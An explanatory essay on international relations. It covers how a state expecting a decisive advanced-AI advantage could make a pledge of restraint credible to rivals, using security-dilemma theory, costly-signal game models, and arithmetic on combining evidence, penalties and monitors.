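# Combining partial measures to make a commitment to restraint credible

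## Why is a powerful state's promise of restraint hard to believe?

In international relations, restraint means that a state does not threaten its rivals' survival or independence, even if it becomes able to. A state that expects to grow much stronger than its rivals has a selfish reason to promise restraint, because a rival that expects to be destroyed or subjugated may attack while it still has a chance. The promise removes that motive if the rival believes it. Political scientists call a pledge about future conduct a credible commitment when the other side believes the state will keep it. States have long found such commitments hard to make. The possibility that the United States will have very capable AI well before China does is a new and extreme case of this problem.

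### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) introduced the term "security dilemma" for the result. Groups that live side by side without a common government have to worry about attack, so they gather power. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours gather power in turn, even if no group wants conquest.

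*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British saw it as a threat.

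Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether the offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether a state can tell its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones. Together, these variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
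|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays | The dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often find policies that suit them all |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming others, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states need no offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away |

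Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right of this table and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. Trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but the statesmen of 1914 believed that the first mover would win quickly, and they acted on that belief. Had they known about the defence's advantage, each side could have manned its own fortifications without threatening anyone.

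Scholars still dispute how much these variables matter. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, holds that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, accepts that the variables matter but sees a problem even in the supposedly safe cases. When defence has the advantage, all states, including greedy ones, buy defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself. He argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither offence nor defence has the advantage.

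Jervis argued that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single betrayal would destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Escaping this vulnerability by becoming much stronger than the rest does not solve the problem, because such a state has little to lose from a quarrel and the others therefore hold few "hostages for its good behavior".

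### Why information is not enough

A rival may doubt a promise of restraint because it does not know what the other state wants, and an aggressive state would make the same promise as a peaceful one. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* is the usual reference for this type of explanation, in which states have private knowledge of their own strength and resolve and have reasons to misrepresent both. If this were the only problem, a state could solve it by finding a convincing way to show its aims.

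A promise of restraint can be hard to believe even when two states know everything about each other's forces and intentions. Suppose both can see that in ten years one of them will be able to dictate terms. For now, that state can only promise to behave decently once it has that power. Both sides can foresee that no court will enforce the promise and that the stronger state may do better by breaking it. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by Robert Powell from 2006 as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can cause bargaining to collapse into conflict even between fully informed states. The stronger state may be sincere when it makes the promise, but it cannot ensure that its future government will have the same reasons to keep it.

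A state has to convey something about itself to overcome others' ignorance, but to overcome its own incentive to renege, it has to reduce what it would later gain from breaking its word or remove its ability to break it.

The commitment problem leads to preventive war: an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker, and at the other's mercy, later. (A pre-emptive attack is a different matter, since there the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike.) A little algebra shows how modest a fear can be sufficient. Let $c$ be the cost of a preventive war to each side, and let $V_B$ be the rival's loss if the stronger state eventually exploits its advantage, which here means ending the rival's independence. If the rival puts the chance of exploitation at $p$, then waiting costs it $pV_B$ on average. Attacking looks better when

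$$pV_B > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

If exploitation would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival prefers to attack as soon as it thinks exploitation is more than 10% likely. It may therefore go to war even if it believes the promise is probably sincere. This model is crude because it assumes that the attack would stop the other state's rise and that frightened leaders carefully calculate their expected losses. But it shows why a promise has to be very convincing when national survival is at stake. It also shows why the stronger state should care whether its promise is believed, since it too loses $c$ if the rival attacks.

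Bismarck called preventive war "suicide from fear of death", but Jervis notes that he also said no government that thought war inevitable would let its enemy choose when to fight.

### Advanced AI and the promise of restraint

Several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. The United States starts with advantages, and Patell and Guest point out that a small lead might compound into a much larger one. Some writers, among them the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have claimed that sole possession of such systems might upset nuclear deterrence and give the holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists the ways of undermining deterrence that analysts fear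 most. AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or it might make an impenetrable missile defence possible.

AI seems to belong in the top row of Jervis's table, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes and an outsider can hardly tell which a given system will be used for. Analysts disagree on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, so its column is still an open question.

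Patell and Guest define restraint as a strategy in which the United States decides not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if it gains AI that would by default let it exploit ("trample") them. Restraint in this sense is narrower than arms control. A state could also reassure its rivals by never acquiring the advantage, for instance by preserving a balance of AI capabilities or by not building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at all. A rival would then have to check what the state possesses. Restraint asks much more of the rival, because it has to trust a state that may be able to destroy it not to do so. The advantage for the United States is that it would give up only the option of ending its rivals' independence and could keep the other benefits of leading in AI.

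Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve the United States as well as China, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be terrible for the United States even if it won. They mention that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

Two old problems become much worse when the prospective advantage is this large. The **power shift problem** is that a penalty that restrains a state today may be trivial once that state is far stronger. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit an enormous sum if it ever attacked China's independence. If advanced AI then multiplied the American economy many times over, the sum might become insignificant. Damage to its reputation might also matter less, since a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation can tolerate distrust.

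The **type shift problem** is that a state with benign aims today may have other leaders or other aims by the time it gains the advantage. Even perfect evidence of American goodwill in 2026 would therefore not remove a rival's worry. Jervis had already noted that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Patell and Guest also worry that the same people could change their minds, as in the adage that absolute power corrupts absolutely. No official has ever held power of this kind, so a rival has no record of how officials behave with it and may well assume the worst.

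### Is such an advantage possible?

The case for alarm depends on a capability that may never exist. Fearon makes the most detailed argument against that case, in a chapter of a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To escape nuclear deterrence, he argues, the holder of advanced AI would need either a first strike that disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation, so even a superb computer could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender could also multiply decoys. An enemy could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the country or sending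 them by undersea drone.

In Fearon's view, AI-driven wealth would not be decisive either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Patell and Guest also cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), who share these doubts. A state with a decisive advantage would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting many demanding technical conditions.

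Fearon gives strong reasons to doubt that a state could suddenly and safely conquer a nuclear power, but his argument is weaker for the period before the defender has adapted. He grants that AI could make an existing nuclear force more vulnerable until its owner takes countermeasures, and that rushing to take them may bring its own dangers. He also sets aside the possibility that AI could control or extort a country's leaders, for which he has no answer. Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical that anyone can predict the limits of superintelligence, and compare people who try to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no positive reason to think that the advantage is attainable.

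The risk of preventive war, however, depends on beliefs as well as facts. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on how close anyone is to advanced AI than on what leaders believe about it. The leaders of 1914 went to war on a false belief about military technology, and a false belief about AI could also lead to war. Beliefs about who controls the technology can also be wrong. When the Google subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

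None of this makes an attack likely. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get there first and then copy them, or might doubt that Washington could control AI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons, which would make war far more destructive. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Sabotage and cyberattacks against data centres are a separate worry because they cost much less than open war and are easier to deny. In the inequality above, a smaller $c$ lowers the level of fear at which a rival decides to act. A limited attack can still grow into a large war.

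A rival's doubt about the technology also makes the promise easier to sustain. To fear exploitation, the rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on the way to one, and that it would use that advantage to exploit the rival. Suppose the rival gives the first belief a probability of one half, the second one half if the first is true, and the third 30% if both are true. The overall chance of exploitation is then 7.5%, below the 10% at which war became attractive in the earlier example. If the rival were certain of the first two, the chance of exploitation would be 30%, three times that threshold, and the promise alone would have to bring it down.

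Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion without the numbers. They think a credible commitment would be difficult if everyone were certain that the United States alone would gain overwhelming new capabilities, though heavy policy effort and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. Under more realistic uncertainty, a modest increase in a rival's confidence might keep it from attacking, and that confidence may only have to last until the rival catches up. They still expect any single measure to be inadequate, but hope that combining diplomacy, limits on the AI systems themselves, and institutions that make policy harder to change will make the promise believable.

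## Why does no single kind of signal settle the matter?

Since an aggressive state can promise restraint as easily as a peaceful one, the usual remedy is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands. Schelling wanted to know how the United States could convincingly threaten war to defend its interests around the world. Much of the later theory also concerns threats, and parts of it fail when a state wants to promise peace instead.

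### Four kinds of cost

A costly signal is an act that supports a promise or threat because the sender gives something up to do it, or because it means they would lose something by breaking their word. The loss can be political, reputational or monetary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has applied the idea to AI policy.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two such signals. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. A public pledge does this if voters punish leaders who break their word, which political scientists call an audience cost. Leaders sink costs when they spend something they cannot get back, whatever they do later. Fearon's example was mobilising troops.

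In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the state bears a loss and in whether that loss depends on its later conduct. That leaves two more combinations, which researchers had not studied systematically.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk cost: mobilising troops | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters |
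| **It pays later** | Instalment cost: maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's country | Tying hands: making a public pledge |

A government that builds bomb shelters spends money at once but suffers less if war comes, so it recovers part of the cost by carrying out its threat to fight. Patell and Guest reverse the idea for a promise of restraint, so that the state has to keep the peace to recover its money. It could, for example, leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if it exploits a rival.

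Instalment costs also have a weakness, because a government may stop paying them. Quek estimates that one NATO nuclear base costs about \$260 million a year to maintain. If dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it, an observer can expect the payments to continue. Otherwise, the government may need to tie its hands to make the instalments credible.

Most real signals combine several of these costs. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he committed himself publicly and took on the expense and danger of a naval operation that might last months. He also evacuated American personnel's families from the Guantánamo base, which would have made a war less harmful to the United States.

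Quek tested the four signals separately on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that X had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". A cost of 10 made the threat more credible with all four signals. A cost of 2 helped only if X could recover it by carrying out the threat. The participants were ordinary Americans judging a threat between invented countries, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Beijing would judge an American promise. It gives some reason to think that modest costs add more credibility when the sender can recover them.

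Patell and Guest add a more drastic option, the foreclosure guarantee, which is a step that makes exploitation impossible or very hard instead of merely disadvantageous. An example would be AI systems that reliably refused to help design weapons for subjugating another country, even if the American government ordered them to. A rival that was sure of this would have nothing to fear from those systems. But developers do not yet know how to make AI refuse reliably, and the rival would also have to be sure that there were no secret systems without the restriction.

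### A game of promise and attack

Patell and Guest use a simple game, adapted from models by Fearon and Powell, to work out what each kind of cost can achieve. The strong state moves first and chooses a signal with a cost of $m$, which may be zero. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war or wait. If it waits, the strong state acquires a decisive advantage and either exploits it or refrains.

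The strong state is either restrained, gaining nothing by exploiting the rival, or aggressive, gaining $V_D$. The state knows its own type, but the rival knows only how likely each type is. As before, each side loses $c$ in a preventive war, and the rival loses $V_B$ if it is exploited. Peace is worth zero to both.

Suppose $c = 1$, $V_B = 10$ and $V_D = 8$. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Without a signal, the rival waits if it thinks there is at most a 10% chance that the strong state is aggressive. A more suspicious rival attacks, so the strong state needs a signal to stop it. The table gives an aggressive state's payoff for each kind of signal. A restrained state's payoffs are the same, except that it gains 0 instead of 8 from exploitation.

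| Signal | The rival attacks | The state exploits its advantage | The state refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | $-1$ | $8 - m$ | $0$ |
| **Sunk cost** | $-1 - m$ | $8 - m$ | $-m$ |
| **Instalment cost** | $-1$ | $8 - m$ | $-m$ |
| **Reducible cost** | $-1 - m$ | $8 - m$ | $0$ |

Much of the result follows from the last two columns. A state that has tied its hands or paid a reducible cost loses $m$ only if it exploits, so a larger $m$ makes exploitation less attractive. A state that has sunk a cost or owes instalments loses $m$ either way, so exploitation is still worth 8 more to it than restraint, however large $m$ is.

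Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies and beliefs in which neither side would gain by acting differently. The rival learns which type it faces in a separating equilibrium, where the two types send different signals, but learns nothing about this in a pooling equilibrium, where both send the same signal.

**Tying hands.** Suppose the strong state makes a pledge and would face a penalty $m$ of at least 8 for breaking it. Even an aggressive state would then gain $8 - m$ from exploiting the rival, which is at most zero, so it has no reason to do so. The rival can work this out, so it waits. Both types of state make the pledge because they prefer it to being attacked. This pooling equilibrium exists exactly when $m \geq V_D$. The rival learns nothing about the state's aims, but the pledge protects it whatever they are. The equilibrium also requires the rival to treat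 a refusal to make the pledge as a sign of danger and attack.

In this example, a penalty of 8 is eight times the losses from the preventive war. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. There would probably still be some penalty, because a country that ruled as a tyrant would lose the goodwill it could have had by simply outgrowing its rivals.

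The pledge cannot reveal which type of state made it, because even an aggressive state will make it, however high the penalty. If an aggressive state refuses, the rival attacks and the state gets $-1$. If it makes the pledge, the rival waits, and the state can later choose between payoffs of $8 - m$ and 0, so it gets at least 0.

Patell and Guest can separate the two types only by adding an assumption. Suppose that an aggressive state would lose $r$ by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up and become dangerous, while a restrained state has no such fear. The aggressive state prefers an immediate war to a false pledge only if both of its later options are at least as bad as war:

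$$V_D - m \leq -c \quad \text{and} \quad -r \leq -c.$$

In the example, $m$ must be at least 9 and $r$ at least 1. The aggressive state then declines to make the pledge, and the rival attacks it. Such a state would have to prefer fighting at once, without its advantage, to having the advantage and never using it, which is possible but odd. Separation also leads to war whenever the strong state is aggressive. Pooling binds the aggressive state and prevents war with either type, so it is better if the purpose is to prevent a preventive war.

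**Sunk costs.** An aggressive state will accept a larger sunk cost than a restrained state to win the rival's trust, and adding $r$ does not change this. A restrained state will accept at most 1, because that is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive state will accept up to 9, because it avoids the same loss and can also gain 8 from exploitation later. A sunk cost must therefore exceed 9 to deter the aggressive state, but the restrained state would rather have the war than accept anything above 1.

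This result assumes that both types lose the same amount by sending the signal. Scrapping weapons of conquest, for example, should be a greater loss to an expansionist state than to a satisfied one, because only the expansionist state wanted to use them. Sunk costs can also have a side effect that the model omits. Patell and Guest suggest that voters may dislike a government more for breaking a promise if it also wasted resources on that promise.

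The arithmetic for instalment costs is almost the same as for sunk costs. The state avoids the instalments if the rival attacks, but bears them after either exploitation or restraint. A restrained state will again accept a cost of at most 1 to prevent war, while an aggressive state will accept up to 9.

**Reducible costs.** The thresholds are the same as for tying hands. A deposit of at least 8 restrains an aggressive state. Separation requires a deposit of at least 9 and an aggressive state that would lose at least 1 by leaving its advantage unused. Unlike with tying hands, the state has already handed over the money, so its promise does not depend on angry voters or foreign governments to punish a breach. But the state also loses its deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so a state that had deposited 8 would end up with $-9$ instead of $-1$. Patell and Guest count reducible costs among the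 more promising signals, but they doubt that politicians would agree to a deposit large enough to matter to a far richer country.

### Promises are harder to signal than threats

In Fearon's original theory, a sunk cost can show that a state is willing to fight. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) gives three reasons why peaceful aims are generally harder to signal. One is that a rising state may cooperate today only because others can still constrain it, and its growth will remove that constraint. Growth makes a rising state's threat more convincing, by contrast, because a state that is willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger.

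Peaceful signals are also often dangerous for the states that send them honestly. A state that really is ready to fight risks little by threatening war, but a peaceful state that gives up weapons becomes more vulnerable to attack. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to send such signals, which can make it hard to tell them apart from hostile states. A pledge of restraint partly avoids this problem, because the state keeps its weapons and faces no penalty as long as it keeps its word.

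Yoder's remaining reason is that the receiver may not know which interests lie behind a friendly act. If Washington shared an AI system for medical research, Beijing could not easily tell whether Washington was generally friendly or saw no strategic value in medicine. Bargaining states have a reason to reveal what they care about most, since they want concessions on it, but a hostile state that wants to seem friendly has a reason to conceal it.

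Yoder thinks reassurance is difficult but possible. However, he points out that a state has a reason to reassure a rival only if the rival could otherwise harm it. In Patell and Guest's game, this reason disappears once the rival has decided to wait. A signal that relies on the strong state's wish to seem trustworthy therefore loses the motive behind it just before that state decides whether to exploit its advantage.

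### When the leaders change

So far the strong state has kept the same type throughout the game. Suppose instead that it is restrained when it sends its signal, and the rival knows this, but that it will be aggressive with probability $p$ when it acquires its advantage. If aggressive leaders would exploit the rival, the earlier comparison of war with waiting still applies, and the rival waits only if $p \leq c/V_B$, or 10% in the example. The rival may therefore attack even if it is certain of the current government's good intentions. If each presidential election carried an independent 5% chance of producing an aggressive government, the chance that at least one would do so would be 9.75% after two elections and 14.3% after three, so the rival would attack if the advantage took three elections, or twelve years, to arrive.

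Patell and Guest apply this condition to the pooling equilibrium with tied hands and conclude that drift can break it down. That conclusion needs qualifying, because in that equilibrium the penalty of 8 or more stops even an aggressive state from exploiting the rival. A restrained government that became aggressive would face the same penalty and would also refrain. The rival would lose nothing from the change, so even a 50% chance of it would give the rival no reason to attack.

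Drift becomes dangerous if later leaders gain more from exploitation than $m$, or if $m$ has lost its force by then. Patell and Guest allow for this when they write that the costs of the signal may no longer bind the state once the advantage arrives. Let $V_D'$ be the later leaders' gain and $m'$ what the penalty is then worth to them. The rival should wait if

$$\Pr(V_D' > m') \leq \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

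A pledge with a penalty of 9 restrains leaders who would gain 8 from exploitation, because breaking it would leave them with $-1$. Leaders who would gain 12 break it and come out 3 ahead. Leaders who would gain 8 would also break it if economic growth had reduced the penalty's value to them from 9 to 3, since they would then come out 5 ahead. Leaders who dread leaving the advantage unused need a larger penalty, because they refrain only if $m \geq V_D + r$, where $m$ is the penalty, $V_D$ is the gain from exploitation and $r$ is the strength of that dread. If $V_D$ is 8 and $r$ is 3, the penalty must be at least 11.

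Measures that inform a rival about a state's aims become less reliable if those aims drift. If the president appoints generals who have long defended the sovereignty of other states, the appointments are evidence about the current government, but the next president can replace the generals. Measures that bind the state may weaken as its power grows. A large deposit constrains the next president as well, but because of the power shift problem, it may become trivial to a richer state. A foreclosure guarantee does not depend on leaders' aims or on the value of money, but a richer and more capable state may find a way around it, for example by building new AI systems without the restriction.

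### Can a rival read intentions at all?

Some scholars think signals of peaceful intent hardly work even before leaders change or power shifts. John Mearsheimer and other "offensive realists" hold that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must therefore assume the worst. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato 2014) defends this view at length, and Rosato's 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, summarises it.

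Rosato notes that governments keep their plans for using force secret. Even in the United States, only a handful of people know the plans, and those people can lie about them. Outsiders would also struggle to infer the plans from a state's form of government or its goals. Scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony, and even a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals.

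Rosato does not think behaviour is much better evidence. Great powers rarely disarm significantly, because this would leave them vulnerable. They also need a mixture of weapons, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they could not agree which weapons were offensive. Past conduct is informative only if the same leaders still have the same goals in the same circumstances. Hostile states try to look peaceful, and peaceful ones may try to look tough to deter an attack. In his 2021 book, he argues that mistrust persisted even in supposedly friendly periods, such as the rapprochement between Britain and the United States and the end of the Cold War.

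*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) replied to him directly. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the reasoning that Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have developed in their wider work. Glaser argues that an uncertain state may run less risk by trying cooperation than by starting a hostile spiral with a state that might be friendly. Kydd supports this kind of optimism with a formal model in which friendly and hostile states lose equally if another state betrays them, but only a hostile state gains by betraying others. A hostile state that cooperates therefore gives up an opportunity that a friendly state does not value. If the stakes are right, friendly states will risk cooperation and hostile ones will not.

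In Kydd's game, two states meet twice, with higher stakes the second time. If the stakes of the first meeting are too low, a hostile state cooperates to win trust that it can betray later. If they are too high, a friendly state does not dare to cooperate. Kydd proves that there is always a range in between where only friendly states cooperate, however little the states trust each other at first. With the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes's version and a 20% chance that each state is friendly, this range works out to between 40% and about 67% of the stakes of the second meeting.

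Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, friendly players recognised each other best when the stakes of the first meeting were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than in his model, and many pairs of friendly players still competed. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation substantially, although Kydd had claimed that friendly states could overcome it. The experiment gives some support to both sides, because signals of peaceful intent carry information but people often fail to make full use of it.

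Kydd and Glaser have the better argument about present intentions. Rosato shows that a state cannot be certain of another's aims, but the rival in Patell and Guest's game does not need certainty. If its estimate of the risk of exploitation falls from 15% to 8%, it stops preferring war. A state that always assumes the worst ignores information that could help it avoid a needless war.

Kydd's test is less useful against a state that expects a decisive advantage. The test works because a hostile state cannot resist the prize in the first meeting. In the example above, the prize must be worth at least 40% of what the state could gain later. If the state expects to dominate the world, hardly anything available today is worth that much, so a patient aggressor will pass the test. Yoder and Haynes mention later models in which states can still reassure each other while power is shifting, so the obstacle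 may not be absolute. Rosato also considers uncertainty about future intentions a much greater problem than uncertainty about present ones. Kydd's model does not address uncertainty about future intentions, because its players never change type.

Rosato's scepticism applies less to measures that bind. He dismisses international institutions partly because nobody can force powerful states to obey them, which is a version of the power shift problem. But he describes his main examples, the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations, as having allowed no penalties against states that broke the rules. In the terms of the game, their members promised restraint with $m$ close to zero, so their record is poor evidence about a promise backed by a penalty larger than the gain from exploitation. A rival could rely on such a promise without knowing the other state's intentions, provided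 it could check that the penalty was real and would still be large enough once the other state had the advantage.

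## When do several weak measures reassure more than one?

A package is a set of partial measures that a state adopts together or in sequence to support one commitment. Patell and Guest suggest that layering several measures "may be sufficient", but their game contains only one signal at a time, so they do not model this. The calculations below are therefore a reconstruction of how layering could work, with illustrative numbers. As before, each side loses 1 in a preventive war, the rival loses 10 and an aggressive state gains 8 from exploitation, and the rival attacks if it thinks the risk of exploitation is above 10%.

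Partial measures can combine in three ways. They can give the rival more evidence about the strong state's aims, they can add to what that state would lose by exploiting the rival, and some can detect violations that others punish.

### Adding evidence

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 50% chance that the strong state will get it if so. But this rival sees a 60% chance, instead of 30%, that the state would then exploit it. The overall risk is

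$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 15\%,$$

so the rival attacks.

Evidence about the state's aims changes the last figure. The change is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 60% chance means odds of 3 to 2. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the odds of aggression halve when the rival sees the state do something that a restrained state is twice as likely to do as an aggressive one.

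Suppose the president appoints generals who have long defended the sovereignty of other states. A restrained government would certainly do this, and an aggressive one would do it half the time. The odds of aggression fall to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, and the overall risk falls to 10.7%, but the rival still attacks. Now suppose the president also signs a law that requires Congress to approve any first strike. An aggressive president who had made the same appointments would sign it only half the time. The odds fall to 3 to 8 and the overall risk to 6.8%, so the rival waits.

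| Measures that each halve the odds | Risk if the advantage has a 25% chance | Risk if the advantage is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 27.3% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 8.6% |

A rival that is certain the advantage is coming will wait only after four such measures. In general, let $A$ be the chance that the state gets the advantage and $q$ the initial chance that it would exploit it. The package needs the smallest $n$ for which

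$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1}{2^n} \leq \frac{t}{1-t}, \quad \text{where} \quad t = \frac{c}{A V_B}.$$

A threshold like this could easily mislead a government that tries one measure at a time. The appointments alone bring the risk most of the way down to 10%, but the rival would still attack. If the government saw no change in the rival's war plans, it might drop the appointments as useless, even though adding the law to them would have been enough to prevent the attack.

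It is optimistic to assume that every measure halves the odds, because an aggressive state will put up with a lot to win trust. If it would copy every measure, the odds stay at 3 to 2 and the risk is still 15% after ten measures. A package of evidence therefore has to include something an aggressor would be less willing to do, such as scrapping weapons that are useful only for conquest.

### Adding penalties

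The penalties for exploitation have to total at least 8 to restrain an aggressive state, but no single penalty has to be that large. Suppose a government that broke its promise would face a penalty of 2 from lost goodwill abroad, 1 from trouble with Congress, and 5 from losing AI chips it had placed in another country's custody. These add up to 8, which is just enough to restrain it.

The costs must still be real after power has shifted. If $m_i$ is the size of each penalty and $s_i$ is the share of it that the state expects to bear once it has its advantage, the package restrains an aggressive state when

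$$s_1m_1 + s_2m_2 + \dots + s_nm_n \geq V_D.$$

Patell and Guest warn that a state with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force, although it would have to attack the custodian and the rival at the same time. If the state thought it had a 40% chance of recovering the chips, the deposit would deter it only as much as a penalty of 3. The total would fall to 6, and an aggressive state would break its promise.

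Penalties totalling less than 8 are useless when everyone knows that exploitation is worth 8, but they can help if the rival does not know how much later leaders would gain. Suppose the advantage is certain, and the 60% chance of aggression consists of a 40% chance of opportunists, who would gain 4, and a 20% chance of committed expansionists, who would gain 12. A penalty of 5 deters the opportunists and leaves the rival with a 20% risk. Two pieces of evidence that each halve the odds of expansionist leaders then reduce the risk to 5.9%, whereas the rival needed four pieces without the penalty. This is a good reason to combine the two kinds of measure, because a moderate penalty can deter opportunists, and the evidence then only has to make committed expansionists unlikely.

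### Detecting violations and punishing them

A penalty is useful only if someone notices the violation in time. The conquest of a country is hard to hide, but the preparations may be easy to hide, and a custodian who learns of them too late may have nothing left to confiscate. If monitors have a chance $d$ of detecting a violation in time, and the state would then forfeit $F$, the expected cost of a violation is $dF$. With a forfeit of 10 and one monitor that catches half of all violations, the expected cost is only 5, which is too little to stop an aggressive state. If either $d$ or $F$ is zero, the expected cost is zero and the measures deter nobody.

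Three independent monitors of the same quality would all miss a violation only one time in eight. The expected cost is then

$$\left(1 - 0.5^3\right) \times 10 = 8.75,$$

which is more than the gain of 8. Two monitors would give 7.5 and fail. The state could get the same protection from a single monitor by raising the forfeit to 17.5, but extra monitors may be easier to arrange than such a large forfeit.

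Security measures at nuclear sites also depend on one another. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that a security system has to detect attackers, delay them and defeat them. Even the best guard force cannot help if nobody notices the attackers or if they finish before the guards arrive. A site with plenty of guards and no alarm should therefore buy an alarm before it hires another guard.

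### Why measures fail together

The figure of 8.75 assumes that a violation that escapes one monitor is no more likely to escape the others. Engineers often make the same assumption about backup equipment. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes a case from Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*. If a car's braking circuits are independent and each fails one time in ten, two circuits will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand.

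*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how such calculations misled the aviation industry. A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines, and engineers thought the loss of all four so unlikely that airlines taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash, which clogged all four engines until the aircraft had dropped below the cloud. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed for a similar reason on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer was identical, so it did the same a few milliseconds later.

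Monitors can share a weakness too. Suppose all three rely on records of electricity use, and the state can hide a fifth of possible violations from those records. Each monitor still catches half of all violations, and the monitors fail independently on the violations that aren't hidden. Together they catch 76% of violations instead of 87.5%, so the expected loss from a violation is 7.6 and an aggressive state goes ahead. Adding monitors of the same kind would never raise the expected loss to 8, because they would always catch less than 80% of violations.

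This problem is worse for treaties than for aircraft, because an aggressive state would search for the shared weakness. Bunn makes a similar point about nuclear sites, where designers have to worry about intelligent attackers who may think of a plan the designers missed. Suppose a state has eight ways to break its promise, and each of three monitors watches four of them. Together the monitors watch seven. A state that chose at random would face the same 87.5% chance of detection as before, but a state that knew about the gap would use it and escape detection. The 87.5% figure holds only if the state cannot predict where the monitors will look.

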